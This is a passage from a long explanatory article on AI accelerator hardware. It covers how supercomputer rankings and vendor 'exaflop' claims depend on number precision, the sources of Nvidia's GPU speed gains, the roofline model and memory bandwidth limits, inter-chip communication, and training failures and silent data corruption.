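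The ranking also leaves out much of the hardware used for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), only 27 new systems joined the November 2026 list, the fewest in its history, because AI data centres absorb so much new equipment. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's organisers as saying that growth has shifted to "AI factories". The "world's fastest supercomputer" is therefore the machine with the highest 64-bit score on this list, which may not be the one with the most computing power for AI.

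### A test that allows shorter numbers

A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets machines do most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes its two stages. The machine first factorises the matrix of equations at low precision, which takes most of the computation, and obtains a rough solution. It then improves that solution step by step, a process called iterative refinement.

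A single equation shows the principle. To solve 3x = 1, suppose the computer has only a crude value for one third, 0.3. Its first answer is x = 0.3, but 3 × 0.3 is 0.9, which is 0.1 too small. Multiplying that error by the same crude 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03, so x becomes 0.33. The next round gives 0.333. Each round adds a digit, as long as the computer calculates the remaining error accurately. With millions of equations, these rounds take little computation compared with the factorisation, so a machine can get an accurate answer mainly from fast, imprecise arithmetic.

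TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives both scores for the leading systems:

| System | HPL, exaflops | HPL-MxP, exaflops | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |

LineShine drops from first to fourth because it has only CPUs, without the accelerators that make short numbers so fast on the other three.

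### One exaflop in one rack

In 2025 Nvidia presented its GB200 NVL72 as the first single rack to reach one exaflop. A guest article in VentureBeat compared it with Frontier, the 74-rack machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was the first to reach an exaflop, in 2022. The article concluded that performance density had risen about 73-fold in three years and called this a tripling every year, but tripling every year for three years gives only a 27-fold increase.

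The article mentions that Frontier's exaflop used 64-bit numbers and Nvidia's used 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. That difference accounts for most of the 73-fold gain. Frontier scored 11.4 exaflops on HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision benchmark, or about 0.15 exaflops per rack, so Nvidia's rack is rated six to seven times as fast as one of Frontier's. Even this comparison favors Nvidia, because it sets a specification against Frontier's measured performance.

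Nvidia had already used "exaflop" this way in 2022, when it advertised a group of 256 connected H100 chips as supplying "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute". The arithmetic is right, since 256 times 3,958 trillion is 1.01 quintillion. At 64 bits, the same chips peak at about 0.017 exaflops.

### Ironwood and El Capitan

Google made a bolder comparison in April 2025, when it introduced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. In *Ironwood*, the company said that a full pod of 9,216 chips reached 42.5 exaflops, "more than 24x" the computing power of El Capitan, which it put at 1.7 exaflops.

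The smaller number, 1.742 exaflops, is El Capitan's measured 64-bit speed on the HPL benchmark at the time, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024). The larger number, 42.5 exaflops, is 9,216 times the peak 8-bit speed of a single Ironwood chip, as DCD's *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* (2025) pointed out. Google labelled the format later that year, on a slide in ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) that describes the 42.5 exaflops as "using FP8 Precision".

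El Capitan's chips can also do 8-bit arithmetic. The analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan calculated that their combined 8-bit peak is 87.36 exaflops, according to TechRadar's *Google says that its AI behemoth is 24x faster*. That is 2.05 times the pod's peak, and the ratio is the same at 16 bits. ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* gives a figure of at least 85 exaflops, based on 43,808 accelerators at 1.96 quadrillion operations per second each.

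When both figures are 8-bit peaks, the pod is about half as fast as El Capitan instead of 24 times as fast. Google's Ironwood chip does 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, more than twice as many as one of El Capitan's accelerators, but El Capitan is faster overall because it has nearly five times as many chips.

HPL-MxP gives a result in between. The pod's 42.5 exaflops is about 2.5 times El Capitan's 16.7, but this again compares a peak speed with a measured one. For a proper comparison, both machines would have to run the same test. ITdaily doubts that Ironwood would do well on the 64-bit version, since Google did not design it for such work.

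### Which work needs 64 bits

Many scientific simulations calculate how something changes over a huge number of small steps. If the numbers have too few bits, the changes can be lost to rounding. In the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats, 2,048 + 1 is still 2,048, because the format has no room for the last digit. The same thing happens at about 17 million with 32-bit numbers, and only at about 9 quadrillion with 64-bit numbers. The HPL-MxP organisers write that models in physics, chemistry and biology mostly require 64-bit accuracy, while 32 bits or fewer are enough for machine learning.

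Some of the demand for 64-bit numbers comes from habit, though. In the Oak Ridge National Laboratory article *Researchers develop open source mixed precision benchmark tool*, a researcher says that simulations that solve large systems of equations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers throughout. With iterative refinement, some of these simulations could do most of their work with shorter numbers.

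AI developers also need a minimum number of bits, but a much lower one. SemiAnalysis reports that models running at 4 bits on Nvidia's chips lose some quality compared with 8 bits, so the highest advertised speed may not be usable for every model. Nvidia has nevertheless designed its newer chips around short formats. According to Patel and colleagues, it replaced many of the 64-bit units in its B300 chip with 4-bit and 6-bit ones. This raised the dense 4-bit rate by more than 50 per cent over the B200 but reduced the chip's capacity for the 64-bit arithmetic that HPL measures.

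## Why accelerators became faster

Nvidia's replacement of 64-bit units with 4-bit ones is typical of how the company has made its chips faster. Its highest advertised speed for a single GPU rose about 5,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X in 2012 to 20,000 trillion for the B200 in 2024. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, slides for a US National Academies workshop, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), compared these two chips and split the gain into five factors, attributing only a threefold increase to better manufacturing.

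| Cause | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 4) | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more operations | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process ("28 nm" to "4 nm") | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two dies in one package | 2 | 1.0 |
| **Product** | **4,800** | **12.2** |

The product of the individual causes is close to the actual ratio between the two speeds, which is 5,076. Because the causes multiply, their contributions are easier to compare in doublings, which add, than in percentages. About seven in ten of the doublings come from shorter numbers and larger instructions.

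The same slides give the speed of each chip along the way, in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | Year | Advertised peak | Gain | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | – | (32-bit numbers) |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7× | still 32-bit |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1× | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9× | matrix units |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1× | 8-bit integers in the matrix units |
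| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8× | sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2× | 8-bit floating point |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 5.0× | 4-bit numbers, second die |

Dally's chart labels all of these as 8-bit integer speeds, although the speeds for half of the chips are for calculations with longer numbers, and the B200's is for shorter ones. The gain also depends on which chip is the starting point. Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, on two older GTX 580 cards, which Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) lists at 1.58 trillion operations per second each. Measured from one of those cards, the gain would be nearly 13,000-fold.

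### Fewer bits

Shorter numbers save so much energy and chip area because a chip multiplies by combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Two 32-bit integers therefore need 1,024 one-bit products, while two 8-bit integers need only 64. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that, with an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, close to the expected sixteenfold difference. The 8-bit circuit also takes up a twelfth of the area, so many more fit on a chip.

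Shortening numbers saves less energy when moving them than when multiplying them. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, so halving the bits only halves the energy. Reading 32 bits from a small memory on the chip takes 5 picojoules, which is more than a 32-bit multiplication takes, and reading them from separate memory chips takes 640 picojoules.

This makes the factor of 32 hard to check. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the gain at fourfold from 32 to 16 bits, fourfold again from 16 to 8, and "almost" fourfold from 8 to 4. These gains multiply to nearly 64, but he counted 32. The published speeds of the H100 and B200 only double with each halving below 16 bits, and three doublings would give a factor of eight. His 32 is better read as a rough estimate based on the energy of arithmetic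 than as a ratio of published speeds.

### More work per instruction

A chip has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers before it can multiply them. Dally put this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU, using the same older process as a reference. A 16-bit multiply-and-add itself takes only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all of the energy goes to preparation. Nvidia responded by making each instruction do more arithmetic.

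| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 | 83% |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 21% |

The matrix instruction produces 16 numbers, each of which takes four multiplications and four additions, for a total of 128 operations. The energy per operation, including overhead, falls from about 15.8 picojoules with the first instruction to 1.1 with the matrix instruction. This 14-fold saving is close to Dally's factor of 12.5. Circuits called Tensor Cores carry out the matrix instructions.

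Dally said in Singapore that the overhead of an instruction was about 100 times higher on a CPU than on a GPU. Large instructions let a GPU get most of the efficiency of a chip built for a single task while remaining programmable. He considered programmability important because model designs keep changing, and a chip hardwired for one method of attention could be a poor fit for the next.

### Smaller transistors

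For decades, better manufacturing did most of the work. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, explains why the extra transistors once needed no extra power. A transistor's power is roughly proportional to its capacitance, its switching frequency and the square of its voltage. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, while the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4:

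0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and run them 40 per cent faster without getting hotter.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current while switched off. At a constant voltage and frequency, the same shrink cuts the power per transistor to only 0.7 times its previous value, so twice as many transistors need 1.4 times the power. Heat became the limit, and since then a chip's speed has depended heavily on how much energy each operation takes.

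Dally therefore measured the contribution of manufacturing by performance per watt. The process names went from 28 to 4 nanometres, which would have led him to expect a sevenfold gain, but he found a threefold one. He said the names are "a little bit made up". He considers the spacing of the metal wires on the chip a more meaningful measure, and it shrank slightly less than threefold.

Moore's law has slowed as well. The A100 of 2020 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. Nvidia gives 208 billion for its Blackwell design, or 104 billion on each of its two dies. The count per die therefore took about four years to double. John Hennessy of Stanford observed in a January 2026 talk, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, that the time between generations of manufacturing technology is growing and that on-chip memory is shrinking more slowly than arithmetic circuits.

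Chipmakers see their own role as larger. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of Nvidia's AI chips. Its former chairman, Mark Liu, and its chief scientist, Philip Wong, argue in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* that semiconductor technology has received too little credit for AI. They think better transistors made the improvements in design and software possible. AlexNet ran on 40-nanometre chips, and the first ChatGPT ran on 5-nanometre ones. They also report that "energy-efficient performance" has tripled every two years for 15 years.

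Liu and Wong's threefold gain every two years is much faster than Dally's threefold gain in 12 years, partly because their measure combines energy efficiency with speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years and 32-bit speed per watt every 3.0 years. Over two years, these trends multiply to 1.8 × 1.6, or about 2.9, which is close to Liu and Wong's figure. Their total also includes chip design and packaging, whereas Dally's covers only the manufacturing process, so some of the disagreement is about what to count as semiconductor technology. Adding the second die would double Dally's figure to six.

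### Larger packages and more power

Chipmaking machines cannot print a die larger than about 800 square millimetres. The H100 is close to that limit, so for Blackwell Nvidia joined two dies of about that size with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. Dally conceded that his 5,000-fold gain "is really 2,500" per die.

SemiAnalysis likewise cautions that Blackwell's gains must be judged against its silicon area of about 1,600 square millimetres. The B200 does 2.2 times as many dense 16-bit operations per second as the H100, but it has two dies, so each die is only about 10 per cent faster than an H100. Most of the fivefold step from the H100 to the B200 in Dally's chart came from doubling the silicon and halving the length of the numbers.

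Chips also draw more power, although Dally does not list this as a cause. By his figures, energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same 12 years, so if speed rose 5,000-fold, the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. His factors multiply to 2,400 without the second die, which adds power as well as speed. That is nearly twice the efficiency gain he reports, because the factors are round numbers meant to explain a trend.

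The table compares the dense speeds of three Nvidia chips to show how much of the recent gain came from power. The A100's figures come from slides Dally prepared for a talk to the ACM, a computing society. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 design, come from its June 2026 datasheet, which assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one configuration.

| Chip | Power, watts | 16-bit speed, trillions/s | Per watt | Speed in shortest floating-point format | Per watt |
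|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 312 | 0.8 | 312 (16-bit) | 0.8 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 989 | 1.4 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 2.8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 | 4,000 | 2.2 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 19 |

In six years, 16-bit speed rose almost 13-fold, but power rose 4.5-fold, so operations per joule rose less than threefold. This measure of efficiency doubled about every four years, more slowly than in Epoch AI's earlier trend for 32-bit numbers. Measured with the shortest number format each chip supports, efficiency rose about 25-fold. Most of the efficiency gain therefore depends on whether AI developers can use the shorter formats.

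### The pace at a fixed format

Epoch AI also measured progress with the length of the numbers held constant. It found that 16-bit speed grew 36 per cent a year, doubling every 2.3 years, with a similar trend for 32-bit numbers. At that rate, a chip would become about 40 times as fast in 12 years. A 5,000-fold gain over the same period would require speed to double about every year.

The published speeds of Dally's first and last chips show where the difference comes from:

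| Step | Speed, trillions/s | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| K20X to B200, ordinary units, 32-bit | 3.9 to 62 | 16 |
| B200, ordinary units to matrix units with shortened 32-bit numbers | 62 to 1,100 | 18 |
| B200, from there to 16, 8 and 4 bits | three doublings | 8 |
| B200, counting skipped multiplications | one doubling | 2 |

These factors multiply to about 4,600, a little under 5,000 because Epoch AI lists a lower speed for the B200 than Dally used. A trend in ordinary 32-bit speed would include only the first factor. The other three come from changing what the chip does and are hard to repeat. Epoch AI estimated in a 2023 study that matrix units and shorter formats sped up a typical chip as much as three to nine years of ordinary progress would.

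The causes Dally gives only loosely match the two chips' published speeds. He attributes a factor of six to the manufacturing process and the second die together, but 32-bit speed rose 16-fold. More power probably explains part of the difference, since he measured the process by performance per watt. The 16-fold rise is still only about half of what Epoch AI's trend would give over the period, probably in part because Nvidia was devoting a growing share of its silicon to matrix units.

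Epoch AI's 16-bit figures are not entirely uniform either. They list the H100 at 130 trillion operations per second, its speed on ordinary units, but the B200 at 2,200 trillion, its speed on matrix units. The difference between those entries is 17-fold, while the like-for-like gain is 2.2-fold. The 32-bit series doesn't have this problem and gives a similar rate, so the trend seems sound.

### Accelerators from 2016 to 2026

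The table lists dense 16-bit speeds because most of these chips support 16-bit numbers, which developers have long used to train models. Every chip except the P100 uses matrix units. The speeds for Google's chips come from Hennessy's talk, those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips come from Epoch AI, and those for Rubin come from Nvidia.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit dense peak, trillions/s | Memory, gigabytes |
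|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 21 | 16 |
| Google TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 16 or 32 |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 380 | 128 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,200 | 192 |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 1,300 | – |
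| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 670 | – |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,300 | 192 |
| Huawei Ascend 920 | 2025 | 900 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 |

The table shows that the largest chips have improved faster than Epoch AI's trend, which also covers small, low-power chips. Nvidia's 16-bit speed rose 32-fold between the V100 and Rubin, doubling every 1.8 years. Google's rose 50-fold in eight years from a lower starting speed. The table is not a ranking of the companies, because AMD and Amazon have since released newer chips.

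Rubin is even more specialised for short numbers than its predecessors. It does 4 quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion with 4-bit numbers. Going from 16 to 8 bits more than quadruples its speed, whereas it only doubled the H100's. Rubin's gain is close to the saving Dally calculated for multiplication, though it also reflects Nvidia's decision about which circuits to include.

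Speed has fallen in some other formats. According to the June datasheet, Rubin does 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, down from the A100's 624 trillion. That is the unit printed on Dally's chart, so by that measure Nvidia's 2026 GPU is slower than its 2020 one. Rubin's ordinary 64-bit speed is 33 trillion operations per second, slightly below the H100's 34 trillion, although the datasheet also lists 200 trillion for 64-bit matrix products that Rubin emulates on its Tensor Cores.

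### Which gains can happen again

Even larger instructions would improve efficiency very little. Dally said overhead is down to about 11 per cent on the GPUs Nvidia now ships, so removing it entirely would make them only about 1.1 times as efficient.

Number formats can get only a little shorter, since halving a 4-bit format twice leaves a single bit. Those two halvings would make a chip four times as fast if each doubled its speed, or 16 times as fast if each quadrupled it. When Nvidia's newest GPUs were the Turing generation of 2018, The Next Platform reported that Dally didn't expect formats to get much shorter than 4 bits, because accuracy suffers appreciably below that. In 2026 he said Nvidia could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that some coding schemes store a value in less than one bit on average. Such schemes mainly reduce storage and data movement, since the chip generally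 has to decode the values before calculating with them.

Nvidia made 4 bits usable by choosing more carefully which values the 16 available patterns represent. Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Sixteen evenly spaced values over the whole range are about 0.11 apart. If the developer instead rounds everything beyond ±0.2 to ±0.2, the spacing falls to about 0.027, so most weights become four times as precise while a few outliers become badly wrong. Dally said the best cut-off makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. These improvements would be hard to repeat at 2 bits, which allow only four patterns.

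Training in 4 bits is harder than inference in 4 bits, because rounding can erase the small changes each training step makes to the weights. Developers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the weights and use the short format only for the large matrix products. The strongest evidence that this can work at 4 bits comes from Nvidia, whose researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix products in NVFP4 and some layers at higher precision. The model's scores were close to those of an 8-bit run. By the 6ND rule, the run took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2 per cent of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so it doesn't show whether the method works for the largest models.

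Commercial use has moved faster in inference, where Nvidia names several companies that run NVFP4 models in production. Nvidia now markets the format for training too. In 2024, its headline training speed for a Blackwell rack was for 8-bit training, while its Rubin datasheet lists a 4-bit training speed. In the same datasheet, however, Nvidia assumes 8-bit precision when it projects how fast Rubin will train GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

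Sparsity has so far given developers less than its advertised factor of two. Merritt's *Wide Horizons* quotes Dally as saying in 2023, "We're not done with sparsity." Dally suggested removing more weights and skipping zeros among the numbers that pass between layers. But on Rubin, Nvidia's sparse 4-bit speed is only 1.4 times the dense speed.

Packages can keep growing for some time. Liu and Wong write that TSMC can already fit compute dies with a combined area six times that of the largest printable die into one package, and they forecast GPUs with more than a trillion transistors within a decade, about five times as many as Blackwell has. But the extra silicon costs money and needs power and cooling, so larger packages make each GPU faster without greatly increasing operations per dollar or per joule.

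Better manufacturing can still help, but Dally sees "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself" (quoted in NUS, 2026). He expects more from chip design, including the use of logarithmic numbers. These turn multiplication into addition and have a smaller worst-case error than floating-point numbers of the same length (9 per cent instead of 13 in his 4-bit example). Adding logarithmic numbers is difficult, but a chip can put off most of that work until the end of a long sum.

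Nvidia's products have already closed part of the gap with its research chips. In 2023 Dally presented a tiny 4-bit test chip that did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt at very low voltage. Rubin's advertised sparse speed works out at 28 trillion per watt for a complete GPU, which leaves a gap of about 3.4-fold. In his 2024 slides, Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about ten times as efficient, compared with the 1,250-fold gain of the previous 12 years. Hennessy judged that the easy gains from specialised chips were "largely harvested". When a listener in Singapore doubted that the next decade could match the last, Dally agreed that some of the easy steps were gone but still saw room for "a bunch of doublings".

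## What peak speed leaves out

Dally's doublings are doublings of peak speed, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic units never wait. In practice they spend much of their time waiting, mostly for data from memory or other chips. A chip generating text for a single user may use less than 1 per cent of its peak.

### The roofline model

Engineers estimate how much of the peak a job can use with the roofline model. Suppose a job takes F operations and has to move Q bytes between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. At a peak throughput of P operations per second, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds. At a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second, moving the data takes at least Q/B seconds. A well-programmed chip does both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time:

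attainable speed = F ÷ max(F/P, Q/B) = min(P, B × I)

Here I is F/Q, the number of operations the job does for each byte it moves. On a graph, speed rises with I in a straight line and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses the model to compare all the main types of AI chip.

The line goes flat where B × I equals P. For the H100 with 16-bit numbers, this break-even point is

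989 × 10¹² ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 295 operations per byte

A job with fewer operations per byte runs at a speed set by the memory, and faster arithmetic would not help it.

Most of the arithmetic in training lies above the break-even point. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes 2N³ operations, and at 16 bits the two inputs and the result occupy 6N² bytes. If the chip moves each matrix only once, it does N/3 operations per byte. For N = 4,096 that is 1,365, more than four times the H100's break-even point. Multiplications with N below about 890 are below that point.

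### Generating text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip reads all the weights the model uses. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. At that ratio, the H100 can do at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.34 per cent of its peak. Processing the user's prompt is much more efficient, because the chip can handle all the prompt's tokens together and reuse each weight many times.

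A chip with much lower arithmetic speed can be better for one-user generation. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on attention, compares two Nvidia chips for the Chinese market. The H800 has a break-even point of about 295 operations per byte, like the H100. The H20-3e has only about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, so its break-even point is about 31. At one operation per byte, the roofline model predicts that the H20-3e will be faster.

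The roofline gives an upper limit, and real chips can fall well below it. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured how fast four Nvidia GPUs generated text for one user. Running the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5, the small L4 used about 81 per cent of its memory bandwidth, but the H100 used only 27 per cent. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast, and it did arithmetic at roughly a thousandth of its peak speed.

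Chen suspected that the computer's CPU was slowing the GPU, because it has to start each of the many small programs, or kernels, that run a model's layers. Starting them takes about as long on a fast GPU as on a slow one. When the GPU instead replayed a recorded sequence of kernels, the H100 became 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. That supports the explanation, but the H100 would still reach only about a third of its bandwidth, so something else must also be slowing it down.

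Serving many users together, known as batching, uses much more of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so 32 users give 32 operations per byte of weights. By this estimate, 295 users would be enough to reach the H100's peak speed.

Users share the model's weights, but each has a separate conversation. To avoid repeating earlier work, the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads them all for each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes, needs a cache of 1.3 gigabytes per user at 4,096 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 131,072. The table applies the roofline to that model on enough H100s to hold the weights and caches, and gives the highest share of peak speed the chips could use. It ignores communication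 between chips.

| Users served together | 4,096 tokens each | 131,072 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 32 | 9% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 27% | 3.8% |
| no limit | 38% | 3.8% |

Batching can raise the chips' output about a hundredfold when conversations are short, but it soon stops helping when they are long, because nearly all the bytes the chips read then belong to individual users. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for an experimental kind of model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Without a way to share the cache, the model's operations per byte stayed 5 to 22 times below the break-even points of two GPUs, however many users the GPUs served.

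A batch can also be too small to use all of a large chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test with 32-bit arithmetic and 32 texts at a time. The H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's L40S, so it should have been faster by the roofline estimate, but the L40S matched or beat it on four of the five kinds of layer. Only the widest layer had enough parallel work to use all of the H100.

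### The gap between memory and arithmetic

The break-even point rises when arithmetic speed improves faster than memory bandwidth. In its 2023 study of 47 accelerators, Epoch AI found that 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and bandwidth about every 4.1. Over a decade, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed by about 20 and bandwidth by about 5. The 32-bit trend excludes matrix units, so the gap was wider for AI.

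*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports a similar gap for Nvidia's GPUs, whose 64-bit speed rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, expect the gap to keep growing. At 16 bits, however, Nvidia's newest chips have narrowed it. The table uses the bandwidths Chen used for the A100 and H100, and Nvidia's announced bandwidths for the other chips.

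| Chip | 16-bit dense peak, trillions/s | Memory bandwidth, terabytes/s | Break-even, operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100, 80 GB (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 153 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,200 | 8 | 275 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 22 | 182 |

From the V100 to Rubin, bandwidth rose 24-fold, not far behind the 32-fold rise in 16-bit speed, and capacity rose as much as 18-fold.

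The gap returns when the chip uses shorter numbers. Rubin's 4-bit peak of 35,000 trillion operations per second gives a break-even point of about 1,590 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so each user adds four operations per byte instead of the one it adds at 16 bits. Rubin would still need about 400 users to reach its peak at 4 bits, compared with about 180 at 16 bits.

Nvidia got the extra bandwidth partly by adding more memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, the V100 has four stacks and Rubin has eight, and the maximum bandwidth of a stack rose from 307 to 2,048 gigabytes per second between those two generations of memory. But the price of this memory rose by about 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth.

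### Communication between chips

Large training runs add another delay because thousands of chips have to exchange results. Developers usually run many copies of the model on different text and combine the changes to the weights after each step. Within a copy, several chips may each hold part of a layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different groups of weights, called experts, so the chips have to send tokens to one another.

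The links between chips vary greatly in speed. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip's links within a rack, counting both directions, and 400 gigabits per second for its links to other racks. In one direction, a chip can send 900 gigabytes per second within its rack and 50 gigabytes per second to other racks, an 18-fold difference. Reflection therefore used only the faster links inside a rack for traffic within layers and between experts.

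Chips can also exchange one batch of results while they compute the next. This works only if each chip has some circuits free to handle the communication. In Beam's training, a routine that normalises the numbers between layers occupied so many circuits that communication stalled. Reflection replaced the routine, and each training step took 10 per cent less time.

Scaling efficiency is the share of the ideal speedup that a job achieves when it runs on more chips. A job that runs 3.6 times as fast on four times as many chips has an efficiency of 90 per cent. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficiency of about 90 per cent on the Aurora supercomputer as the job grew from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles, a 32-fold increase. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) claims 99 per cent for three quarters of Google's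 workloads on up to about 3,000 of its TPU v4 chips.

Adding chips helps less when the job is short. The MLPerf Training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* lists times for the language model DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 chips: 5.5 minutes with 2,048 chips, 3.1 minutes with 4,096 and 2.0 minutes with 8,192. Four times as many chips made the run only 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 68 per cent. A training run that lasts weeks gives each chip more work between exchanges of data, so it may not lose as much efficiency.

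### Failures and silent errors

Large clusters also break down often. Beam's main training run lasted 21.9 days and had to recover from 103 interruptions, or about one every five hours. At the same rate per chip, a single GPU would run for about three years between interruptions. But the chips in a training run depend on one another, so one failure can stop them all.

Developers limit the work lost in a crash by regularly saving the state of the training run as a checkpoint. After a crash, the software replaces the faulty machine and resumes from the last checkpoint. For Beam, this usually took about ten minutes, but the chips then needed about another 50 minutes to get back to 95 per cent of their normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before they reached it. Reflection also used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran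 less important work until they were needed.

A run's goodput is the share of its time spent on steps it keeps. Beam's was 77 per cent, although the total time includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. After engineers made changes that included adjusting the fault detection and the timing of checkpoints, goodput reached 92 per cent for the last fifth of the steps.

In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the training program uses it. Jouppi writes that "failure is a good option" by comparison, because a crash shows that something is wrong and engineers can then go back to a checkpoint. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta traced six interruptions to silent errors in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, and Google estimated one such event every week or two when training its Gemini models. *The Anatomy of Silent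 Data Corruption* (2026) puts Meta's cases at 1.4 per cent of all unexpected interruptions, which implies about 430 interruptions in total, or about eight a day.

Those counts cover only the errors that engineers noticed. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) tested what unnoticed errors might do by inserting faults while a model trained on one GPU. Some faults seriously disrupted training, depending on which bit changed and where. The experiment did not test how such an error spreads through a cluster.

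### Utilisation in real training runs

Utilisation, the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's own arithmetic, captures most of these losses in one number:

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)

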